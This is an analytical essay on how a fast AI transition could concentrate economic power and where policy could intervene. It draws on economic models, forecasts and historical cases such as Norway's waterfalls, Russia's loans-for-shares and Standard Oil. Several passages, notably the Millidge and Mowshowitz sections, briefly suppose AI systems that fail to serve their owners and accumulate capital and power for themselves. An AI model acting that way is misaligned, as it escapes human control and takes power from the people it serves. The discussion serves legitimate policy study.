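# Where policy can intervene in a fast AI transition before economic power becomes concentrated and hard to reverse

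## How a fast AI transition could concentrate economic power

Economic power is the ability to direct resources and shape other people's options through ownership, income or control of inputs that others need. Most people hold a little of it because they work. Their wages let them choose what to buy, employers have to offer terms they will accept, and governments depend on the taxes they pay. In a fast AI transition, AI would take over a large share of economically valuable work within years rather than decades. Much of the power workers now hold could then pass to the owners of AI systems, the chips that run them and the firms built on both.

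A fast AI transition could concentrate economic power in four steps. Firms replace paid labour with AI, and the money they used to pay in wages goes to owners instead. That money gives owners more influence over companies and governments, which they can use to protect what they own from taxes, rivals and voters. A policy's effect depends on which step it targets. A tax on AI profits changes only who keeps the proceeds, and firms can still replace workers. Requiring a human to take certain decisions keeps some people in jobs but doesn't affect who owns the data centres.

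| Link | Where law and policy could act |
|---|---|
| AI replaces labour | Rules on which decisions AI may lawfully take; the balance between taxes on wages and taxes on AI capital |
| Income moves to owners | Limits on what AI systems may own; public stakes in AI firms and capital accounts for citizens; taxes on capital and consumption; wider access to chips and models |
| Owners gain influence over firms and the state | Competition law and rules on company control; human authority over official decisions |
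| Influence protects ownership | Democratic review of major decisions; laws that take effect once a measure crosses a set threshold |

### Capital share and gross substitutes

National income goes either to people for their work or to the owners of assets such as buildings, machines, software and land. The owners' part is the capital share. Whether it rises as an economy adds capital depends on how easily firms can swap capital for labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which firms shift their mix of capital and labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is proportional to

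(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. When σ is above 1, adding capital raises capital's share of income, and capital and labour are gross substitutes. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so adding capital lowers the share, and the two are gross complements.

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 to workers and 40 to owners. Its capital then doubles while the number of workers stays the same.

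| | Before | After, complements (σ = 0.5) | After, substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 136 |
| Paid to workers | 60 | 94 | 70 |
| Paid to owners | 40 | 31 | 66 |
| Capital share | 40% | 25% | 49% |

In the middle column, owners have twice as many machines and earn less from them in total. In the last column they earn much more, but wages rise too. With a hundred times the original capital and σ still at 2, owners would receive 87% of all income and workers would still earn more than four times what they started with. So a rising capital share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. It makes them a smaller part of the economy. (The example changes only the quantity of capital. AI also changes what machines can do, and that can push wages down directly.)

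### Trammell and Patel on inequality after full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this distinction to AI. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, while the hands become more valuable. They also compare capital to water in a desert. An oasis owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if every owner does this, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops and everyone who uses water gains.

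They cite a good deal of evidence for this reading of history. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies finds that, at least in the United States, firms cannot easily substitute capital for labour. Inventors have mostly designed technology to save labour, as one would expect if labour is the scarce input. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of the record, though it has lately reached 44% in US business outside farming.

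Full automation would end the correction, because once robots and computers can do everything that production needs, an extra machine is useful without an extra worker. The value of an extra machine would then fall less quickly as machines multiply. Wages would no longer pull income back towards workers, and Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to approach 100%. In a note added in January 2026, they define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can feasibly make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work then, and their wages might even be very high.

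Who owns the capital then matters far more than it does now. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth (corrected from 0.83). If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

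Richer and poorer households own different kinds of assets, though. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares are much better placed to gain. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock is above 0.9, with the richest 1% of households owning 54% of it, the next 9% owning 39%, and the bottom half owning 1%. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, and their share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation for this rise is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, so small investors will pay less for a share than large investors who can investigate. Many AI start-ups get much of their value from technology of this kind.

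The same logic applies between countries. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and putting underused workers to work with it. If labour stops being scarce, they could no longer grow quickly this way, and national incomes per person would roughly follow the capital each country already has. Oil and minerals would not make up the difference, since income from natural resources is only about 5% of world income.

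Trammell and Patel don't say when this will happen. They conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Critics have attacked that conclusion as much as the forecast.

### Institutions that need people

Trammell and Patel focus mostly on income. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures serve ordinary people at all. First, people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need human labour and thought to function, so those who run them have a practical reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

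AI could weaken ordinary people's influence over the economy and the state. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers get their money from work. If they lose their wages and redistribution doesn't replace them, they lose their main say over what the economy produces. Strikes have no force if the employer can run on AI. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI profits has little financial reason to keep its citizens well represented. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds that large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone with an AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade workers that the project was acceptable.

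Economic power could become concentrated without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms that hand work and decisions to AI because their competitors do. In their account, AI is also cheaper for these firms, partly because employing a person brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, almost none of which apply to using an AI system. Workers and employers who expect a task to disappear also stop investing in the skills for it, which makes it disappear sooner.

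The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich through dividends or public payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to buy land, energy and other basics because AI-run activity can outbid them. The relative case requires weaker assumptions and would be hard to notice from growth figures or living standards.

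This argument about incentives has no formal model or historical test behind it, and its claim that political voice depends on economic usefulness is open to dispute. Trammell and Patel think it should be possible to keep democratic control after labour has lost most of its value. They add that redistribution might get easier, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. Both claims depend on democracy surviving the transition, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

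### Reasons to doubt it

The oldest objection is that demand for human work will last. If even a few important goods still need people, households will spend more of their budgets on those goods as AI makes everything else cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Trammell and Patel accept that it could raise labour's share of income as long as AI only raises productivity. People may also go on paying for human athletes, performers and carers. Trammell and Patel reply that labour's share can fall even if some jobs remain, provided buyers see the machine-made version as a reasonable substitute and don't shift their spending towards the human one. Whether they will depends on their tastes, and no one has good data on what those will be when the alternatives are nearly free.

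In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but disputes how far. He points out that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing without bound. Unbounded growth requires each new machine to earn more than the return savers require plus the value the machine loses each year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes that harder, because next year's chip makes this year's obsolete. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, capital would have to return more than 33% a year forever. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 60% or 70%. Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would fall largely on workers while their labour still matters.

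He is right to distinguish a rising capital share from a total one, and Trammell and Patel pass too quickly over the cases in between. They would presumably answer that self-replicating factories could earn far more than 33%, which nobody can check today. But even a partial rise could send much more of national income to the richest households. If capital income were distributed as ownership of public stock is now, the richest tenth of households would collect about 37% of national income from capital alone at a capital share of 40%, and about 65% at a share of 70%.

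In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds the premises implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital, that courts will respect property claims of any size, and that a human government will still be able to collect taxes. If AI systems are allowed to own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with most of it, because the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek returns. He worries about wealth turning into power, but not about unequal wealth itself, because a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable in so rich a world, as long as people could still enforce it.

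Albrecht thinks the scenario is too extreme and Mowshowitz thinks it is too tame, so their criticisms don't combine into a case for calm. Mowshowitz also objects that Albrecht's model treats how easily capital replaces labour as an open question, when the scenario assumes that it already has. That objection is fair against a critique of the endpoint, but Albrecht is mainly interested in the decades before it, when most of the policies in question would have to work.

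A more direct case for dispersal appears in the 80,000 Hours profile, which lists the ways its own warning could be wrong:

- AI may reach a ceiling in important abilities such as persuasion or research.
- Automated AI research may speed progress up only a little, so that no developer gains a lasting lead.
- Ordinary regulation may be enough to spread the gains, because voters, the press and today's powerful people all stand to lose from extreme concentration and will resist it.
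- Fear that AI systems won't reliably do what their owners want may slow their use and make them a risky tool for anyone seeking power.

The profile also notes that strong commercial competition would give ordinary customers better models, and that a shift in spending from training models to running them could let more companies reach the frontier. Railways offer some historical support, since Trammell and Patel themselves observe that most of the growth from railways went to people who shipped goods on them, and little to the engineers and owners. Economic power is also fairly dispersed today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

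Of these reasons, resistance by people who already hold power seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on a particular forecast about the technology. But resistance requires people to see what is happening and have time to act, and both are less likely in a faster transition.

### How fast the transition looks

The best recent evidence on speed comes from the AI developer Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on METR's central measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as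 fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may say little about messier work. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These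 findings count against the hope that automated research will have only weak effects.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This matters for governments that plan to rely on developers' measurements.

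Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. Several simple extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but METR's report influenced the change most, so the forecast is not independent evidence.

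The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a much slower timeline. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, using a definition that includes outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047.

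Differences in definition don't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone for white-collar work, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as the panel's. Timing explains a little of it, since the panel answered before METR's findings appeared. Track records favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, that experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to treat 2050 as too late for a central estimate, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because unexpectedly fast progress in what models can do doesn't show how quickly companies will reorganise around them.

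Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could automate all occupations only by 2116. All these dates are for what AI will be able to do, and wages and profits change only when firms use it. That could lag by months in software and by many years in hospitals or construction. A tax or ownership scheme that takes three years to legislate would arrive in the middle of the transition if Lifland and colleagues are right, but about two decades before the panel's milestone if the median expert is right.

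## Why concentrated economic power can become hard to reverse

Concentrated economic power is hard to reverse when the people who have lost out can no longer correct it by ordinary political or economic means without unbearable sacrifice. As long as they can, a tax or ownership law that arrives late in a fast AI transition could still work. Any one of three mechanisms could make correction this difficult: the owners' wealth may keep growing faster than everyone else's, the owners may use that wealth to block laws that would reduce it, or other people may lose the means by which they have pressed for change, such as strikes. For example, a rich group with no political influence would still pull further ahead if its assets kept growing faster.

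### How a lead compounds

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning a group's wealth divided by everyone else's. A group that owns 1% of all wealth has odds of 1 to 99, and a group that owns half has odds of 1 to 1. If the group's assets grow g percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, then after t years

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(gt)

with g written as a decimal (0.05 for five points) and growth compounding continuously. Going from 1% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 99, which takes ln 99 / g years, or about 4.6 / g.

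| Growth gap | Share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.6% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 92 |
| 10 points | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 46 |
| 20 points | 6.9% | 36% | 80% | 23 |

Even with a 20-point gap, the group owns less than a tenth of everything after ten years. Most of the change comes in the following two decades.

Removing the gap in growth rates stops the group's share from rising but doesn't bring it back down. If a law ends a 20-point gap after 15 years, when the group owns 17%, the group keeps that 17% indefinitely. To return its share to 1% through growth alone, everyone else's assets would have to grow 20 points faster than the group's for another 15 years. A single transfer of wealth could do it immediately, but it would have to take 94% of what the group owns, compared with 63% after only five years. Narrowing the gap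 therefore achieves most at the beginning, and later it can't restore the earlier distribution without a transfer of ownership.

The formula takes the size and duration of the growth gap as given. Growth here means growth after taxes, spending, gifts and bad investments, and 20 points is an enormous difference to sustain for two decades. 80,000 Hours considers a more extreme version, in which one AI developer outgrows the rest of the world for so long that it ends up with more than 99% of resources, but treats it as speculative because the developer would have to keep its monopoly throughout. The gap would also shrink if rivals copied the leader's technology or if ordinary savers could buy into the fastest-growing firms. Trammell and Patel doubt that savers could, since so much of the value lies in private companies. If an established group's assets grow more slowly than those of newcomers,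 g is negative and the group's share shrinks.

### Why early winners block further reform

Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property gives its owners political power only if they are free to invest it as capital. He calls this discretionary property. A company can put considerable pressure on governments by threatening to build its next data centre in another country, while a family that owns its home has little comparable leverage.

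The most useful account of how owners turn such influence against reform is *Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998), which studied the former communist countries. It found that those who had gained first from the reforms did the most to stall them: managers who had become owners, bankers, local officials and organised criminals. In the early 1990s, many economists had expected the main threat to come from workers and pensioners. They predicted a J-curve, with living standards falling before they rose, and feared that voters would remove the reformers during the fall. They therefore advised governments to shield themselves from voters until enough people had gained. Voters did remove reforming governments, but the reforms mostly survived.

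Hellman's explanation is based on economic rent, a return above what was needed to bring about an investment or activity. If a government frees foreign trade but keeps domestic oil prices low, a manager can buy oil at the subsidised price and sell it abroad at the world price. The manager has good reason to support free trade but oppose freeing domestic prices, which would wipe out the profit. So early winners back reform until their rents peak, then use their money and connections to stop it there. They want to keep the half-reformed system rather than return to the old one. Hellman calls this a partial reform equilibrium. It can last because the gains go to a few people who can organise easily, while the costs are spread across everyone.

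Hellman's data are consistent with this argument. He grouped the countries by how far they had reformed and compared inequality in 1987–88 with 1993–94. The Gini coefficient rose by 18% among the most advanced reformers and by 30% among the slowest, but by 43% and 53% in the two middle groups, which also lost the most output. In Russia, inequality doubled and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Countries with stronger political rights had reformed further (a correlation of 0.78), so Hellman proposes restraining the winners by giving the losers more say. He cautions that correlations across a couple of dozen countries can't establish the cause.

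Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested Hellman's model against the J-curve in 25 post-communist countries, using inflation and growth as measures of success. Democracies did better than other regimes when unemployment was low. When it was high, they did as well on short-term reform and better on long-term reform. This is strong evidence against the fear that angry voters will turn against reform. It is weaker evidence for Hellman's claim about the winners' influence, which matters most here, because Slantchev could find no way to measure influence that works through private contacts and bribes. Hellman also predicted that short-lived democratic governments would perform better than stable ones, but they did not.

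The political scientist Frye argues that the winners from reform have strong reasons to ally with presidents and help them gain power. Frye also reports that presidential power grew most where wealth had changed hands quickly and party systems were fragmented. These winners may thus weaken the institutions that could later restrain them. But the Carnegie Endowment (1999) judged that competition among winners over rents in Russia had helped cause the crash of August 1998 and had also reduced those rents, which might make later reform easier.

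A half-finished AI policy could create the same kind of winners. For example, a government might subsidise data centres and let firms replace staff freely, but put off deciding whether the public should get a share of the profits. The firms that gained would have a motive to keep that decision from ever being made, and the money to try.

### Strikes, taxes and other means of pressure

People without much property have often won concessions by refusing to do something the powerful needed. Workers went on strike. English parliaments withheld taxes from kings until the kings accepted limits on their power. Regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. These refusals worked because the powerful could not manage without the people refusing. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI ran the armed forces as well as the economy, uprisings would fail along with strikes, and people living under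 such a regime could be weaker than any disenfranchised group in the past.

If a few AI companies provided most of a government's tax revenue, the power to withhold taxes would shift from citizens to those companies. The government could largely ignore a tax strike by citizens, but it would have to take seriously a threat by one of the companies to leave.

Votes are different because no democracy ties them to having a job. Pensioners produce little but have great influence over what governments do, which is a fair but partial objection to the idea that political power simply follows economic usefulness. It is partial because pensioners have always lived alongside a working majority that expects to retire one day. Elections are also held years apart, so a transition that took two or three years could happen entirely between two of them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025)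 describes the breakdown of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very grave effects, which seems more accurate than calling collapse inevitable.

People may also gain bargaining power by withholding information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate over the information that AI companies train on. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a person who sells it alone gets almost nothing, and most of the value goes to whoever can gather it in bulk. They expect that, without bargaining, this will end in a "capital singularity", with financial and market power held by very few people. They want governments to make clear that such organisations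 don't break competition law. The proposal would work best soon, because its strength depends on AI companies needing fresh human information, and companies that can train models on other models' output will need less of it.

### Norway's waterfalls and oil

Norway is a clear example of a country that acted before most of the wealth existed. Private people could own waterfalls there, and around 1900 foreign investors began buying them to generate electricity for industry, often from owners who had no idea what the waterfalls were worth. Tonne (1983), then a senior official in Norway's energy ministry, recounts in *Energy Policy* how the government drafted and introduced a law within a few days in April 1906, the year after independence from Sweden. The law, which became known as the "panic act", required any buyer, Norwegian or foreign, to obtain a licence called a concession.

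The lasting rules came after another eleven years of argument. Under the Concession Act of 1917, a private company could hold a waterfall for at most sixty years, after which the waterfall, dams, tunnels and power stations passed to the state free of charge. Norwegians call this rule *hjemfall*, or reversion. Owners challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1918.

Building continued under the emergency law. The first licence listed in the labour ministry's register (Arbeidsdepartementet, *Meddelte Vasdragskoncessioner*, 1915) went to the company Tyssefaldene on 10 May 1906, about a month after the bill appeared. By 1925 Norway produced 12% of the world's aluminium, and its hydroelectric output rose about ninefold between 1920 and the Second World War. Tonne concedes that the reversion rule may have put off some investors for a time, and that nobody can calculate how many.

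Private companies' share of Norway's electricity fell from 36.5% in 1957 to 14% in 1977. Reversion accounts for only part of this, because the state also built many power stations and public companies could hold concessions with no time limit. The Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Industrial Licensing Act* (1917), as amended to 2004, still prevented anyone but the state from acquiring a large waterfall without a licence. Public ownership had also gained defenders. *Power for Generations* (Skjold, 2009), a history of the state power company Statkraft, describes how the parliamentary majority elected in 2005 blocked every attempt to sell part of the company, with most of the public behind it.

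Norway repeated the approach at sea. After Dutch drillers found a giant gas field at Groningen in 1959, oil companies grew interested in the North Sea, and in May 1963 Norway declared sovereignty over the seabed off its coast. Its first major oil discovery, Ekofisk, came in 1969. The early licences were fairly generous to the companies, but the state set up its own oil company in 1972 and added a special tax on oil profits in 1975. The proceeds later went into a public wealth fund. Because the state had settled who owned the oil before anyone knew how much there was, it could raise its share later without taking anything back.

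### Russia's loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government needed money, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election he seemed likely to lose to the Communists. A banker, Vladimir Potanin, proposed that businessmen lend money to the state and hold shares in large state companies as security. According to Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010), investors lent about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies, including the oil producers Yukos and Sibneft. If the government failed to repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares. The government did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves in rigged auctions.

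Treisman shows that many writers exaggerate when they call the scheme the origin of Russia's oligarchy. The stakes made up 8% to 10% of the value of a very small stock market, and only eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 *Forbes* list of billionaires had taken part. The new owners also ran their companies well once they had firm control. Between 1999 and 2003, output at the oil companies sold to them rose by 62%, compared with 15% at three state-owned oil companies. Acting early against concentrated ownership could mean losing gains like these.

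Treisman's details nonetheless support Hellman in a way the popular story doesn't, because they show early winners choosing which reforms would apply to them. The original plan covered 43 companies, but most of their managers got them taken off the list. The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who bought shares in companies they already ran. At October 1995 market prices, managers at two oil companies gained about $542 million, while the three best-known oligarchs gained about $185 million.

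After Yeltsin won reelection in July 1996, the government had a chance to undo the deal cheaply by repaying the loans and reselling the shares, some of which had risen considerably in value. It didn't, and Potanin joined the government. Treisman suspects that the reformers thought a fight with the lenders was too dangerous while Yeltsin was awaiting heart surgery.

But the new owners were not secure either. From 2003, Vladimir Putin's government broke up Yukos through tax claims, and a state oil company took over much of it. That removed one oligarch without spreading his power more widely. For *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2006) had to work through more than 500 intermediate owners to find out who controlled Russian industry. A public that can't see who owns what is badly placed to demand something better than a transfer from one powerful group to another.

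### The Standard Oil break-up

The United States acted late against Standard Oil. Within roughly a decade of its founding in 1870, the company controlled about 90% of American oil refining. Congress passed its first competition law, the Sherman Act, in 1890. In 1892, Ohio's highest court ordered the company to leave the trust that held the group together, but the owners eventually regrouped through a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was friendlier. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the business into 34 companies.

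By the time the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, new oil fields and new rivals had already reduced the company's share of refining to about two-thirds. Each shareholder received shares in all the successor companies, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each successor. The shares soon rose in price and made him richer. Splitting a company can restore competition, but it doesn't change who owns the wealth it has already accumulated.

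The delay also supports the case for patience, since competitors had already somewhat reduced the dominance at issue before the court ruled. The case against IBM is a stronger example. The US government sued the company in 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case in 1982, shortly after the personal computer had opened a new market that IBM would fail to control.

### Land and conglomerates in occupied Japan

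Policy can still change who owns assets after ownership has become concentrated, as it did in Japan after 1945. At the end of the war, four family-owned conglomerates, or *zaibatsu* (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda), held about a quarter of the paid-up capital of Japanese companies, and tenants worked about 46% of the country's farmland. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out, and sold it to the tenants. It fixed the price in advance, so inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. By 1950, tenants worked about 10% of the land.

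The occupation authorities also dissolved the holding companies through which the families controlled their firms, and sold the shares. A one-off tax took up to 90% of the largest fortunes. The authorities went less far with the firms themselves. In early 1948 they were considering breaking up 325 companies, but the US government now wanted Japan to recover quickly as a Cold War ally, and they broke up only 11. After the occupation ended in 1952, many former *zaibatsu* firms regrouped around banks and bought shares in one another, but the families never regained control.

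Land reform probably lasted better because it created millions of small owners who would vote to keep their farms, while nobody had a comparable stake in keeping Mitsubishi's companies apart. But the landlords and the families lost because their country had lost a war and a foreign army governed it, which left them without a veto. This is close to what "hard to reverse" means, since correction was possible only after a catastrophe that no one would choose.

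### What the cases leave out

These cases are famous because somebody acted or a scandal followed. Historians write less about concentrations that faded without intervention, or about early laws that killed a useful industry or guarded against a danger that never came. The list therefore makes intervention look more necessary and more successful than it usually is. It also omits cases in which owners became too entrenched for anyone to reform anything, and that omission biases it in the other direction.

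Both examples of early success come from Norway, which had advantages that few governments will have with AI. Its waterfalls couldn't be moved abroad, but an AI company can train its next model in another country. Norway also had a capable state and voters who broadly agreed on keeping control of the country's rivers. In all these cases, the economy still ran on human work, so reformers never had to do without the pressure that workers could apply.

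### Why landowners lost out to industrialists

Wealth and market leadership often erode. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital does not guarantee lasting power, using Europe's landed aristocracy as his example. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, which should have favoured them, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without a political revolution.

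Millidge gives several reasons why landowners did not capture most of the gains from industrialization. The valuable form of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and landowners were slow to invest in them. They couldn't buy a share of the whole economy, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had no easy way to invest in. People with the skill to run a factory were scarcer than people with land to rent, so they could keep most of the profit. Landowners also could not tell how much a factory on a given site would earn, so they could not set the rent high enough to capture those earnings.

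Dilution then reduced established owners' share further. If they capture 99% of new value in each round of growth, their share takes about 69 rounds to halve. If they capture half, which Millidge thinks is closer to the truth or even too high, their share falls to about 6% after four rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so a fast transition could displace today's owners sooner.

Landowners lost political power more slowly. Nairn's *Landed England* discusses historian F. M. L. Thompson's question of how England's landed order survived so long after landowners lost their economic lead. Commenters on Millidge's essay add that many heirs of the nobility are still rich, and that conquest and forced land reform ended many aristocracies where markets had not. The example therefore supports the view that concentrated economic power eventually erodes, but over a much longer period than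 a fast AI transition.

Full automation would change who gains from the erosion. The industrialists started with a small loan and a rare ability. Once AI can also found and manage companies, anyone with capital can buy that ability, and a gifted person without capital has nothing scarce to offer. Millidge expects power to spread to AI systems that accumulate their own capital rather than to other people. He expects people's share to fall towards zero even as they live very comfortably.

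One commenter gives the best reply to this. If AI systems reliably serve their owners, the comparison with aristocrats and industrialists fails, because the aristocrats owned the land but not the industrialists' loyalty. Today's owners could then keep their share. If AI systems don't reliably serve their owners, the owners may lose their share, but it wouldn't go to the rest of humanity. The erosion that returned power to ordinary people in the past seems likely to continue only while human skill is scarce, so it is a reason for patience early in the transition but a poor one later.

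### MacAskill on persistent path dependence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether events this century could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way, and the effect lasts for a large part of civilisation's future and predictably makes that future better or worse. He prefers this term to "lock-in", which suggests a state nobody can leave, because often the people in charge could change course but won't.

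Past rulers lost control because they died, because their successors wanted different things, and because new technologies and foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all these causes. A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Leaders might live indefinitely, or leave behind AI systems that closely imitated them. Once society had made most of the discoveries it could make, new inventions would stop disrupting the existing order.

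None of this machinery has to exist at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders first secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. The argument is weaker if each step can fail. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the leaders would have slightly less than an even chance of completing seven. But seven steps would cover 1,270 years, so even an unreliable process could keep them in power for longer than any government in history has lasted.

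In this argument, the first ten years matter most for economic policy. Concentrated power could become irreversible long before anyone had the technology for permanent control, because temporary power would be enough to obtain that technology. The same reasoning applies to rules that spread power. The liberal values of the US Constitution have persisted in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and MacAskill suggests that the Constitution could go on shaping the world for far longer if its principles were built into the institutions that AI enforces.

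## How to judge which interventions matter most and which cannot wait

Governments will have time to pass only a few major laws before a fast AI transition is well advanced. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, on subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased hiring software. Many states had only recently appointed groups to study how AI might affect jobs and inequality. To choose among a tax, an ownership rule and a required public vote, legislators need criteria that apply to all three.

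### Six criteria

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Leverage | How much would the policy reduce concentration if a government enacted and enforced it? |
| Time-sensitivity | How much of its effect or feasibility would disappear with delay? |
| Resistance to evasion | How much of the effect would survive once owners and their lawyers had adapted? |
| Need for international agreement | How much could one country achieve alone? |
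| Cost if the fear proves wrong | What would society lose if power would have stayed dispersed anyway? |
| Risk of moving power to another holder | Who would gain the power that the owners lost, and could anyone hold them to account? |

Evasion is a separate problem from the need for international agreement. An owner can often avoid a tax without leaving the country, for example by relabelling profit as a fee for software. International agreement matters when the activity itself can move abroad, or when a country that refuses to join would gain at the expense of those that join.

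The last criterion is needed because the obvious way to take power from a company is to give it to a government. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, argues that a state controlling the leading AI models would find it hard to stay accountable to its citizens, and that with capable enough models it would become the new unaccountable power. Russia's seizure of the oil company Yukos transferred power from a company to the state without any AI.

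The criteria often conflict, and a single total score would hide this. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein point out that spreading AI among more organisations through policy may also make the law harder to enforce.

### Meadows on leverage

The systems scientist Donella Meadows popularized the idea of leverage in her 1999 essay *Leverage Points*, which ranks twelve places to intervene in a complex system. She put numbers such as tax rates, subsidies and standards at the bottom because changing them seldom changes how the system behaves, although people argue about them constantly. She ranked the strength of feedback loops, access to information, the rules, and the power to change the rules higher. She placed the system's goals and the beliefs behind them near the top.

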